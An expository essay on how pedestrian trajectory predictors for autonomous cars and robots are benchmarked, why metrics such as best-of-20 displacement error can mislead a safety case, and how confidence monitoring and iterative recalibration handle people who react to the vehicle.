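Researchers usually test a pedestrian predictor on recordings of people walking, without a car. They give the predictor the first few seconds of each walk and measure how far its forecast is from where the person went. The test is cheap, repeatable and safe. Its scores are also the easiest evidence for a developer to put in a safety case, but they can stay almost unchanged when a predictor has a gap like the one in Uber's, which had no goal for people crossing away from crosswalks.

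### Five scenes and two distances

The best-known recordings are the ETH and UCY datasets, named after ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) describes them as video from places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones, with 1,950 people in five scenes. *MGTraj* (2025) gives 1,536 people for the same five scenes.

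Researchers train the predictor on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each scene has been the test scene. The predictor receives eight positions of a pedestrian, 0.4 seconds apart (3.2 seconds of walking), and predicts the next twelve (4.8 seconds). The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over all twelve steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step. If a forecast is off by 0.1 metres at the first step, 0.2 at the second and so on up to 1.2 metres, its average error is 0.65 metres and its final error is 1.2 metres.

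Because every forecast needs 3.2 seconds of history, the test leaves out the moments just after somebody comes into view. Schöller and colleagues also discard any stretch of walking recorded as fewer than ten positions, or about four seconds. Somebody who gets out of a parked car and hurries across the road in three seconds would not count towards the score.

### The best of 20 guesses

Many predictors make several guesses about where a person will go, since someone at the kerb may wait or cross. Researchers usually compare 20 guesses with the path the person actually took and count only the error of the closest one, but a car has to act before anyone knows which guess is right.

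Schöller and colleagues showed how much a score can improve when only the best of several forecasts counts. They predicted that everybody would keep walking straight on, then made 20 versions of each forecast by rotating it by random angles. Counting only the best version cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres and the final error from 0.83 to 0.56 metres, although the random angles contained no information about the pedestrians. The effect on a trained network can be much larger. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports that the SingularTrajectory network has a final error of 0.42 metres on one scene if only the best of 20 forecasts counts, and 2.78 metres if all 20 count equally.

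One argument for the best-of-20 score is that a planner that keeps clear of every guess needs at least one of them to be close to the truth. Averaging the error over all 20 would also penalise a predictor for including both outcomes when a person might either wait or cross. But the best-of-20 score ignores the probability the predictor gave the best guess, and where the other 19 went. Suppose one guess in 20 goes into the road for everybody on the pavement. The score will be excellent whenever somebody crosses, but the car must either brake for everybody or ignore the guess that turned out to be right.

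Researchers know about this problem but mostly keep using the score so that they can compare results. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that the score favours predictors that make several guesses, but still uses it as the established protocol. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) also uses it.

### A lower average error and a missed pedestrian

A predictor that makes one guess can also get a misleadingly good score. Suppose 100 people are walking along a pavement, and one turns and steps into the road while the other 99 carry on. Predictor A expects everybody to carry on, so it is off by 0.2 metres for each of the 99 and by 3 metres for the person who steps out. Predictor B reacts to small turns towards the road, but many people who make them stay on the pavement, so it is off by 0.4 metres for each of the 99 and by 0.5 metres for the one who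 steps out.

A's average error is (99 × 0.2 + 3) / 100 = 0.23 metres, and B's is (99 × 0.4 + 0.5) / 100 = 0.40 metres. A benchmark would rank A well ahead, but A would predict a clear road. B also has a drawback, because its false alarms may make the car brake for people who stay on the pavement. The average error doesn't show which predictor is better for a car, since it counts a metre of error on the pavement the same as a metre of error in front of the car.

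### Assuming that everybody walks straight on

The constant velocity model predicts that a person will keep walking straight on, repeating their last observed step. If someone moved half a metre in the last 0.4 seconds, it predicts they will be six metres further on after 4.8 seconds. Schöller and colleagues found that when each method made one prediction per person, the model's average error was 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two leading neural networks of the time.

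Schöller and colleagues found that cutting a network's history to a single step did not make its forecasts worse, and that giving it the true future positions of the 12 nearest neighbours did not improve them. They concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either too hard to predict or too weak to matter in most cases. The qualification "in most cases" is important for a safety case, because an interaction that changes one walk in a hundred barely changes the average error. Schöller and colleagues also suggest that interactions between pedestrians and vehicles may be more predictable than those between pedestrians.

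Networks have since outperformed the constant velocity model on the best-of-20 score. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists an average error of 0.20 metres for MoFlow, a 2025 network, and 0.47 metres for the constant velocity model with random angles. Schöller and colleagues reported only 0.28 metres for the same model. One possible reason is that they included walks that ended after as few as two predicted steps, when errors have had little time to grow. A certifier should therefore compare only scores from identically prepared data.

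The networks' lead is less clear when they make only a single guess. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) found that constant velocity was still a good approximation in most cases, although it missed some common pedestrian behaviour. Robot developers still use it, for example in the planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which applies it to people walking in straight lines.

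### Moving a predictor to another place

Testing on an unseen scene already involves some distribution shift, which can cause large errors, as it did on the ETH scene Hotel. Most people in the Hotel video walk up or down the picture, while in the other four scenes most walk across it. A basic network trained on those four had learned which way their streets ran, and its average error on Hotel was 1.59 metres, against 0.27 metres for constant velocity. When Schöller and colleagues gave the network only the person's movements and no map coordinates, the error fell to 0.45 metres. Randomly rotating the training walks as well reduced it to 0.30 metres.

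Zhao and colleagues tested a larger move. They took predictors developed on ETH and UCY and ran them, without retraining, on the Stanford Drone Dataset. They also entered their own method, TrajEvo, in which a language model writes and improves short prediction programs, starting from simple rules such as constant velocity. These are the average best-of-20 errors for predictors developed without the UCY scene Zara2:

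| Predictor | Zara2 (metres) | Stanford (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| MoFlow (network) | 0.12 | 17.27 |
| EigenTrajectory (network) | 0.14 | 14.53 |
| Trajectron++ (network) | 0.18 | 46.78 |
| TrajEvo (short program) | 0.27 | 12.22 |
| Constant velocity with random angles | 0.28 | 16.28 |

The different units make it hard to tell how much each error grew, but MoFlow fell from first place to fourth and TrajEvo rose from fourth to first. Simplicity alone does not explain this change, since EigenTrajectory still beat the simpler constant-velocity model on the new data.

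Training on more varied data seems to reduce the loss of accuracy on new data. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, trained networks on four driving datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan. For their most accurate network, Wayformer, the average error of the best of six predictions rose only from 0.50 to 0.57 metres. In 50 nuPlan scenes chosen because the car and another road user had to react to each other, it rose to 0.87 metres, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of the scenes. Predictions may therefore be much worse in the encounters that matter for safety than the average error in a new city suggests.

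Safety margins calibrated on one crowd can fail when the crowd changes. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used simulated pedestrians to test the planner by Lindemann and colleagues, which keeps a calibrated margin around each forecast. After the crowd changed, this planner violated the safety constraint more often than one that adjusted its margins to observed conditions such as traffic density.

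### From recorded scores to driving

In a closed-loop test, the predictor's output controls the vehicle, and the people nearby can respond to what the vehicle does. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared how eight predictors performed on recordings and in closed-loop tests. The predictors were first scored on recordings from a traffic simulator. Each one then guided a car through 50 scenarios in the same simulator, with two different planners, and the driving was rated for safety, speed and comfort.

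Tran and colleagues found that the quality of the driving was strongly related to a predictor's average error measured while the car was driving, but not significantly related to its average error on the recordings. A recorded car follows the same path whichever predictor is being tested, but in use a different forecast makes the car move differently, and other road users respond. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to this effect with one planner and 70.3% with the other, based on only eight predictors.

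Computing time, which scores on recordings do not take into account, also affected driving performance. With the simulator running in real time, the constant-velocity predictor, which needs about a millisecond per forecast, scored 0.753 out of 1 for driving, and a network that needs 24 milliseconds scored 0.637. Slowing the simulator thirtyfold narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.761 and 0.742.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested their predictors with two newer planners on the 50 difficult nuPlan scenes. One planner used only the most likely forecast, and the other kept a separate plan ready for each possibility.

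| Predictor | Average error on recordings (metres, best of six) | Scenes with a collision, single plan | Scenes with a collision, several plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 7 | 3 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 8 | 1 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23 to 3.89 | 9 | 2 |

MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, ranked fifth on the recordings but had the best overall driving score of any real predictor when the car kept several plans. The planner mattered more than the network, and the single-plan car crashed in six scenes even when it was given everyone's actual future movements. But with only 50 scenes, the difference between one collision and four could easily be chance. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test left out the reactions that Tran and colleagues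 found most important.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) used far more scenes (9,059). For each of three networks, scenes with a lower average prediction error had slightly worse driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40, and the error had almost no relation to collisions. Slow traffic, rather than greater accuracy, probably explains the worse driving, because when nobody moves far, prediction errors are small and the car makes little progress.

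Accuracy still matters. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the planner that kept several plans drove well until the average prediction error exceeded about 1.3 metres. Below a threshold of this kind, though, reducing the error on a benchmark by a few centimetres is poor evidence that a car has become safer.

### Scoring the errors that affect the car

One remedy is to count large errors separately. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) did this in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, using forecasts 2.4 seconds ahead at an intersection in Aachen, Germany. They also trained a network with a 20% heavier penalty on errors above one metre, which reduced the average error by 9.5% and the number of forecasts that were off by more than a metre on average by 34.8%, from 247 to 161. Adding information about approaching vehicles and crossing places reduced that number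 to 107.

Even then, 9.6% of forecasts were wrong by more than a metre about where the person would be at the end of the 2.4 seconds, which the mean final error of 0.49 metres does not show. Avineri and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of a lower crash risk. The 59,095 forecasts also came from at most about 420 pedestrians, roughly 140 overlapping forecasts each, so a handful of people could account for the whole improvement.

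Counting large errors still treats an error about a pedestrian beside the car the same as an error about one walking away from it. Other scores weight each error by its effect on the car's plan. In principle, the tester runs the planner once with the predicted movements and once with the true ones, then scores the forecast by how much the two plans differ. In the pavement example, suppose the person who steps out has a weight of 1 and everybody else has a weight of 0.01 because they have little effect on the plan. The weighted average error is then 1.61 metres for predictor A and 0.45 metres for predictor B, which reverses the ranking.

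Weighting prediction errors by their effect on the planner's decisions gives a score much closer to what a certifier needs, but the score then depends on the planner. If the planner ignores someone it should have avoided, errors in predicting that person's movement don't affect the score. Tran and colleagues also object that such scores still use recordings, so they don't account for how people respond to the car.

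Da and colleagues weight a predictor's score by how likely the scene is to be critical. A network estimates that probability, p, and the score is p × spread − (1 − p) × average error, where spread measures how widely the predictor's guesses differ. This rewards caution at a busy junction and accuracy on an empty road. The score had correlations of 0.18 to 0.27 with driving quality, so it accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in driving quality between scenes. It could also reward a predictor for scattering guesses in every direction, even if none of them is where the person goes, so a safety case would also need a measure of coverage.

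### Searching for a collision

Testers can also search for failures directly, using a program that makes small changes to a recorded scene, perhaps moving a pedestrian's past positions a few centimetres or having them set off half a second later. The program runs the car's software on the new scene, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to the person, and repeats until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

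Small tracking errors can cause large forecast errors. Suppose the last observed position is 5 centimetres too far to one side. A constant-velocity predictor adds this error to the starting point and again at each of the twelve predicted steps, so the forecast at 4.8 seconds is off by 13 × 5 = 65 centimetres. Tracking in the Aachen recordings is accurate to about 10 centimetres, and an error of that size would shift the forecast by 1.3 metres, enough to move a person's predicted position from the kerb into the road.

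A collision found by searching altered versions of a recorded scene is strong evidence of a fault, provided that the altered scene could happen. It does not show how often such scenes occur, and a search that finds no collision may have been a poor search. The tester also has to decide which changes to allow. An engineer can check a 10-centimetre limit on tracking error against the sensor, but a limit on how sharply a pedestrian may turn is an assumption about human behaviour and needs separate evidence.

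### Pedestrians written in software

Simulation can supply as many rare events as a tester wants, but someone has to program how the pedestrians behave. Many researchers use a rule called ORCA, under which everyone adjusts their speed and direction to avoid collisions. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) showed how much this choice matters in *Learning When to Adapt*. They sent a simulated robot across a 12-metre square with 20 pedestrians. In some crowds everyone made way for the robot, in others no one did, and in the rest only some did.

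A robot controller trained among people who made way succeeded in 99.2% of runs with that kind of crowd. It averaged about 81% over five kinds of crowd, including that one, and about 77% over the other four. A developer who simulated only cooperative pedestrians would have reported a success rate of 99.2%.

Staged tests on a track have a similar weakness, because they cover only the movements an engineer thought to stage. Recordings of real streets can contain behaviour nobody thought of, though rarely. If one pedestrian in a thousand does something unusual, there is a 14% chance that none of the 1,950 people in the ETH and UCY recordings does it, and about a 68% chance that nobody in a scene of average size does.

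### What a score can support in a safety case

A benchmark score can support a claim about how large a predictor's errors are for ordinary walking in places like the recorded ones. The developer should report the error of the most likely forecast, the largest errors, and how many people those largest errors came from. The developer should also report the error of a constant-velocity forecast on the same data and the predictor's results at a site not used in training.

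A bad score is more informative than a good one. If a network predicts worse than a constant-velocity model in an unseen place, as happened on the Hotel recording, it has probably learned something false about how people move, and the certifier can send it back before anyone builds a driving test. The same recordings can show whether a software update has made the forecasts worse.

To support a guarantee that a car will keep clear of people, the developer has to relate the prediction error to the car's safety margin. If the car keeps one metre from each predicted position, the relevant figure is the share of encounters in which the person ended up more than a metre closer to the car's path than predicted. Researchers could calculate this from recordings of streets with traffic, counting each encounter once. The result would still describe only how people behaved around the cars that passed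 on the day of the recording.

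## A robot that checks its own model of a person while it moves

A robot can keep scoring its predictor during use, as well as relying on benchmarks run beforehand. If the person keeps taking steps that the predictor rated unlikely, the robot can trust the predictor less and keep further away. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this check to a small drone that shares a room with somebody walking. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) gives a longer version, and Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), combines the two papers.

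### The Boltzmann model

The drone predicts people with a Boltzmann model, in which they choose better options more often, but not always. Each step u that a person could take from position x has a value Q(x, u). Fisac and colleagues assume that the person wants to reach a goal by the shortest route, so a step loses value for every metre it adds to the journey. The probability of a step is

P(u | x; β) = exp(β × Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β × Q(x, u′))

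where the sum runs over every step u′ the person could take. If β is zero, all steps are equally likely. The larger β is, the closer the best step comes to certainty.

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence instead, because somebody who walks round a puddle that the drone cannot see is behaving sensibly, and the fault lies in the model. The drone therefore keeps a belief b(β), a probability for each of several values of β, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed step:

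new b(β) = P(u | x; β) × b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) × b(β′)

The 2018 paper uses about ten values of β, and the later version five.

### A detour round a spill

Suppose a person is walking at 1 m/s towards a distant door, and spilled coffee that the drone cannot see covers part of the floor. Each second the person takes a one-metre step straight towards the door, diagonally forward to either side, or directly sideways. The value of a step is its progress towards the door, which is 1, 0.71 or 0 metres respectively. The drone considers two possibilities for β, 10 and 0.05, and initially gives each a probability of 50%.

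With β = 10, the probability of a step towards the door is 90%, and of a diagonal step to the left 4.8%. With β = 0.05, both are about 20%. The person takes two steps towards the door, then three diagonal steps to the left to get round the spill:

| Latest step | Belief in β = 10 | Chance that the next step is towards the door | Chance that it is directly left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 55% | 9.8% |
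| Towards the door | 81% | 77% | 3.6% |
| Towards the door | 95% | 87% | 0.96% |
| Diagonally left | 82% | 78% | 3.5% |
| Diagonally left | 52% | 57% | 9.3% |
| Diagonally left | 21% | 35% | 15% |

Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any position where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%. After the second step, the planner can route the drone a metre to the person's left. One diagonal step later, the predicted chance there is above 1%, and the planner has to route the drone further away.

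A long stretch of ordinary walking would make this belief hard to shift. After ten steps towards the door, it would take eleven diagonal steps to bring the belief in β = 10 below one half. The drone therefore moves its belief slightly back towards the starting belief between observations. If this reset covers 5% of the distance each time, three diagonal steps are enough. A small reset preserves old evidence and so slows the reaction, although Bajcsy writes that a small value makes the monitor react arbitrarily fast. A large reset prevents the drone from ever becoming very confident.

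### Recorded walks and a simulated drone

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three set-ups, 48 walks in all. They replayed each walk in a simulation while a drone flew to its own goal, with β either inferred or fixed at 0.05 or 10. They measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to arrive.

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, the three predictors performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the drone with inferred confidence almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further from people than either fixed version and arrived sooner. In the last set-up, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the drone's list of goals. All three versions came about equally close to people, but inferring confidence saved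 several seconds.

The researchers also flew a real drone near a person who was avoiding a spill. When the drone's confidence in its model of the person was fixed at a high level, it came so close that Bajcsy has described the result both as a collision and as a near-collision. When the drone inferred its confidence instead, it made a minor course correction and avoided the person.

The results support inferring β rather than fixing it, at least for people walking round a spill, but they are weak evidence of safety. Even if none of 16 independent walks ended in a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate would be about 17%. The people in the recordings also could not respond to the simulated drone. Fisac and colleagues assume that people ignore the drone, and argue that anyone who does react will tend to avoid it.

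### What the 1% limit covers

The safety argument uses a worst-case calculation of how far the drone can stray from its planned path. For the person's movements, it relies on the 1% limit, which applies to probabilities that come from the model itself. Fisac and colleagues did not measure how often people turned up in places to which the model gave a probability below 1%.

They also estimate the chance of a collision over a whole path as the highest chance at any single moment. A path with a 0.9% chance at each of 20 moments would pass, although the total chance could be anywhere from 0.9% to 18%. They acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk, but argue that the drone keeps replanning and can leave a path as the risk rises.

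Bajcsy later related the predictions to the person's reachable set. If the limit were zero instead of 1%, the drone would have to avoid every position with nonzero probability. For any finite β, those positions make up the whole reachable set, so the method would become a worst-case method. At 1%, lowering β makes the avoided region cover more of the reachable set. Bajcsy notes that the covered share shrinks for forecasts further ahead, and states that this analysis is not a formal safety guarantee.

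It shrinks because uncertainty spreads the probability over a wider area, leaving less at each point. The drone must stay out of a square 0.3 metres wide around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere within 1.7 metres of a point, the chance of finding them in any such square would be just under 1%. Ignoring the allowance for the drone's own tracking error, the planner could then route the drone straight through the middle. This may be why the drone with a fixed low confidence came closer to people at the spill than the one that inferred β, although Fisac and colleagues do not explain that result.

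When confidence is low (β near zero), the model assumes that the person picks a new random direction at every step. After four one-metre steps, such a person is typically about 2 metres from where they started, while someone walking straight to a goal that isn't on the drone's list is 4 metres away. The model therefore puts too little probability on where that second person is heading.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure. The robot's model assumed that a person would walk to one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. A Bayesian predictor without adjustable confidence gave too little probability to the middle path, so the robot collided with the person in simulation. The paper's alternative discards only very unlikely steps and treats all the others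 as equally possible. With this method, the robot stayed clear of the person in the same situation without having to avoid the person's entire reachable set. Someone still has to choose how unlikely a step must be before the robot may ignore it.

### The delay before the monitor reacts

A monitor of this kind can detect that the model is wrong only after the person departs from it. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% confident that its model did not fit. In their simulated bookshop, the robot's model predicted that a person would walk to the door at 0.6 m/s. Detection took at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started, which is long enough to walk between 0.5 and 1.6 metres. It was slowest in a cramped corner, because any step the shelves allowed could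 also have been the start of a walk to the door. It also took longer if the robot began with high confidence in its model.

These are best cases, which assume the person moves in the most revealing way possible. But the predicted region starts to widen before the robot is 90% sure, so a robot may react somewhat sooner. Observing the person more often does not necessarily help. In the spill example, one diagonal step of a metre cuts the odds in favour of β = 10 by 76%. Two half-metre steps along the same line cut them by only 39%, because each involves a smaller loss of value.

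This delay would be too long at a robot bench. If the arm in the earlier calculation began its half-second stop only after 0.9 seconds of monitoring, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.2 metres before the arm stopped, up from 0.8 metres. The 0.9 seconds comes from a different setting, but a safety distance that relied on such a monitor could easily be longer than the one calculated from the fixed walking speed.

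The worst case is a person who fits the model until the dangerous step. Suppose the person in the example steps directly left after the two steps towards the door. The belief in β = 10 falls from 95% to 0.4% in a single update, but by then the person is standing where the planner had allowed the drone to be. With a top speed of 0.25 m/s in each direction, the drone could not have moved far in that second. Similarly, if a worker reached for parts in the usual way all morning and then lunged for a dropped screw, the monitor's estimate of the model's reliability would be highest just before the lunge.

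### Planning for the delay

One approach is to plan for the delay in learning what a person intends. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a driverless car turning left across the path of a car that might go straight on or turn. A planner that assumed it would know the other car's intention after 0.33 seconds caused collisions when its initial belief was uncertain or wrong. When the planner instead allowed for both possibilities for the longest time it could take to learn the intention, the cars stayed more than half a metre apart on average. Calculating that time also requires an assumption about people, because the calculation excludes actions that would be unlikely for someone with that intention.

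Some departures from predicted behaviour also come early enough for the robot to react. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) monitors Trajectron++, a learned predictor, in a scene where a car pulls out from a stop sign while the neighbouring cars stay where they are. The robot car approaches at 21 m/s. With the monitor, it detects the danger 47.8 metres from the stop line and would have to brake firmly, at about 4.6 m/s², to stop by the line. Without the monitor, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes. This is one chosen scene, but it shows that monitoring is most useful when the first odd movement comes a couple of seconds before the danger.

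A robot can also return to worst-case assumptions as soon as its model of a person fails. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) compute the set of situations in which another driver could cause a collision however the robot car responded. While the driver fits the model, the method ignores improbable manoeuvres, which makes this set smaller and lets the car merge into traffic. When the driver stops fitting the model, the method restores the full set. The researchers acknowledge that replacing the worst case with any human model can reduce safety.

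If the car is still outside the full set when the driver does something unexpected, it can switch back to that set and get away. But the smaller set is useful because it lets the car enter situations that the full set forbids. If the driver swerves while the car is in one of them, switching back cannot guarantee an escape.

### Faster predictions for more people

Computing speed limited the early systems, which handled at most two people and moved slowly. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run the same kind of update on a graphics processor by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel. A forecast for one person takes about 8 milliseconds. They tested a wheeled robot among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, at speeds of up to 1.1 m/s.

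The robot had near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also saw people adjust to the robot's movements, a response the model leaves out. Faster computing produces forecasts sooner, but the robot must still wait for evidence from the person's behaviour.

Two of Lu and colleagues' design choices would worry a certifier. With several people in the room, the predicted regions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so they added the assumption that a person standing still would not set off at high speed. This excludes sudden starts, which are the most important movements for a safety case to cover. And when one of their planners found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept to its previous path, which, unlike SARA shield's fallback, need not end in a stop.

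### A monitor in the safety case

A developer can use a confidence monitor to support the claim that a robot becomes more careful after a person behaves in ways the robot's model predicts poorly. To justify this claim, the developer should measure how long the robot takes to respond to the first unusual movement, with many people and in the most cramped parts of the workspace. SARA shield's detector of unfamiliar inputs can reject a forecast before the arm acts on it, so it could complement a confidence monitor.

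The monitor's log may be as useful as its effect on the robot. If drops in confidence became twice as frequent, that would be an early sign of distribution shift. A steady rate would be less informative, because people can move in new and dangerous ways that still look like progress towards a known goal.

None of this measures the rate of dangerous contacts per encounter, which still requires trials with the robot moving and people free to respond. A good average also doesn't determine what is acceptable. *From Gambits to Assurances* asks whether avoiding a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time would be enough for a driverless car, and how to judge that figure if the car achieves it only by always stopping to wait.

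When a robot is within arm's reach of a worker, the monitor cannot replace a safeguard that doesn't need a forecast, such as a stop based on a fixed speed limit.

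## Pedestrians who react to the car that predicts them

A confidence monitor responds only after someone has behaved differently from the model's predictions. If the cause is a change in how the car drives, the developer has some warning, because the developer decides when to make that change. In principle, the car can therefore allow for people's reactions in advance.

### Why recalibrating once is not enough

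Lindemann and colleagues designed a planner that keeps the car outside a margin around each of a pedestrian's predicted positions. In the driving simulator CARLA, they calibrated these margins on 1,500 simulated walks at an intersection, then tested the car on 100 more. The car came too close in one run, while the guarantee allowed five. But the pedestrians in those 100 runs followed paths collected beforehand, so they couldn't react to the car.

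The researchers acknowledge that a robot may change people's behaviour if it gets too close. They suggest widening the tube to cover every pattern of behaviour within a chosen statistical distance of the recorded one, but anyone who does this has to justify the distance they choose.

Suppose a car starts with a tube radius of 2 metres, and recordings show that 0.8 metres would have covered 95% of walks. The developer cuts the radius to 0.8 metres. The car now passes closer to people and drives faster, so more of them stop short or hurry, and the predictor's errors grow. If every metre taken off the radius adds 0.25 metres to the radius needed for 95% coverage, the car now needs 1.1 metres. The developer sets the radius to 1.1 metres, the car becomes more cautious, and the radius needed falls to 1.03 metres. When the developer sets 1.03 metres, the radius needed rises to 1.04 metres. The process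 settles there, but people were walking in front of the car while the tube was too small at 0.8 metres and again, slightly, at 1.03 metres.

### Adding an allowance for people's reactions

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the procedure so that each new radius should already be large enough when the car first uses it:

1. Choose a radius wide enough to be safe, and plan a path with it.
2. Drive that path in many encounters and record how people walk.
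3. Calculate the radius q that these encounters would have needed.
4. Bound how far people's paths could move when the car switches to its next plan, and add that bound to q.
5. Plan with the new radius and repeat until it barely changes.

Step 4 needs a limit on how strongly people respond:

max over t of ‖y_t(π′) − y_t(π)‖ ≤ β × ‖π′ − π‖

Here π and π′ are two driving plans, y_t(π) is the pedestrian's position at time t if the car follows plan π, and ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between the two plans' controls at any moment. If the controls are speeds and β is 0.5 metres per m/s, changing the car's speed by no more than 0.4 m/s at any moment can shift the pedestrian's position by at most 0.2 metres.

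The allowance depends on the next plan, which depends on the next radius, which includes the allowance. To get out of this circle, the researchers assume a second limit, L, on how much the controls change for each metre of change in the radius. The product κ = β × L is then the furthest that people's paths can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. If q is no larger than the old radius, the smallest new radius that satisfies the bound is

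new radius = (q + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ)

In the example, the old radius is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 1.04 metres. This is a reduction of 0.96 metres, so people's paths can shift by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, and adding that to q gives 1.04 metres. The car never uses a radius that is too small, and it reaches the right one in a single round because people in the example respond exactly as strongly as the bound allows. If they respond less, the radius takes several rounds to come down.

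If q turns out larger than the old radius, the formula becomes (q − κ × old radius) / (1 − κ). Suppose the round driven with a 1.04-metre radius had given a q of 1.3 metres. The next radius would be 1.39 metres, but the developer should also look for the cause of the excess. If κ is right, q should exceed the radius in use only by small sampling errors, so a large excess suggests that people respond more strongly than assumed. The developer sees this only after the car has driven with the wrong radius.

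### When the radius settles

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius settles if κ is below 1/3, meaning that people's paths shift by less than a third of a metre for each metre of change in the radius. The proof also assumes that a radius exists at which the procedure can settle. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from that radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This limit is 2/3 when κ is 0.25, so the distance shrinks, but 2 when κ is 0.5, so the distance could double.

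Close to the limit, small calibration errors can have large effects. If each round's calibration is off by at most C, the proof bounds the final error by C/(1 − 3κ). At κ = 0.3, a calibration error of 5 centimetres in each round could leave the radius half a metre from where it should settle.

The safety guarantee applies to each round separately, whether or not the radius settles. It holds for a chosen share of walks, with a chosen confidence in that round's calibration data. Both of the paper's case studies use a 90% share and 95% confidence. Over 20 rounds, the permitted 5% chances of a bad calibration add up to 100%, so the developer has no guarantee that all 20 radii were large enough. Requiring more confidence in each round would fix this with a modest amount of extra data.

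A lower miss rate requires many more recordings, and every round needs new ones. With the inequality used in the paper, a miss rate of one in a thousand at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million encounters per round. That number is so high largely because the inequality is loose. If the encounters are independent and the developer uses the largest error as the radius, about 3,000 are enough.

### The simulated pedestrian and the five drones

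The first case study simulates one car and one pedestrian for five seconds. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and moves away from the car, more strongly the closer it comes. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. They compared their method with simpler rules, using 1,000 runs per round.

With their method, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and the tube kept covering at least 90% of walks. When they recalibrated every round without the allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage again fell to almost zero.

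This is good evidence that a car's influence on people can invalidate a coverage guarantee, and that the allowance can preserve the guarantee when the bound is correct. However, the simulated pedestrian only moves away from the car, while a real one may step in front of it.

In the second study, a drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 metres after one round and to about 1.02 metres after five. The update formula reproduces the first step, since κ = 0.6 and a calibrated radius of 1.31 metres give (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82.

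A κ of 0.6 is well above 1/3, so the proof of convergence does not cover this study. The radius probably settled anyway because it was mostly shrinking. As long as it only shrinks, the factor per round is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 here.

The drone study recorded no collisions, even under the rules without an allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little between rounds. The study shows that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but not that the allowance prevented any collisions.

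### Measuring how strongly people respond

The guarantee depends on β, but the proof's bound on it is too loose to be of much practical use. A small change in one of the pedestrian's steps affects every later step, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. Even if the car never comes within 0.8 metres of the pedestrian, a rough calculation for the first case study gives a β of about 190 metres per m/s. With that β, driving 0.1 m/s faster could shift the pedestrian by up to 19 metres in five seconds, but apart from random noise, this pedestrian can't walk more than 7.5 metres in that time.

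The researchers acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative and suggest estimating the limits from data. A developer would drive with several radii, measure the radius the car needs each time, and take the steepest slope between any two results. Suppose the car needs 0.8 metres when it drives with a radius of 2 metres, 0.9 metres when it drives with 1.5, and 1.1 metres when it drives with 1. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.4, so κ is at least 0.4, which is already too high for the convergence proof. It could be higher still below 1 metre, where the developer has no data and could collect them only by driving among people with a radius not yet known to be safe.

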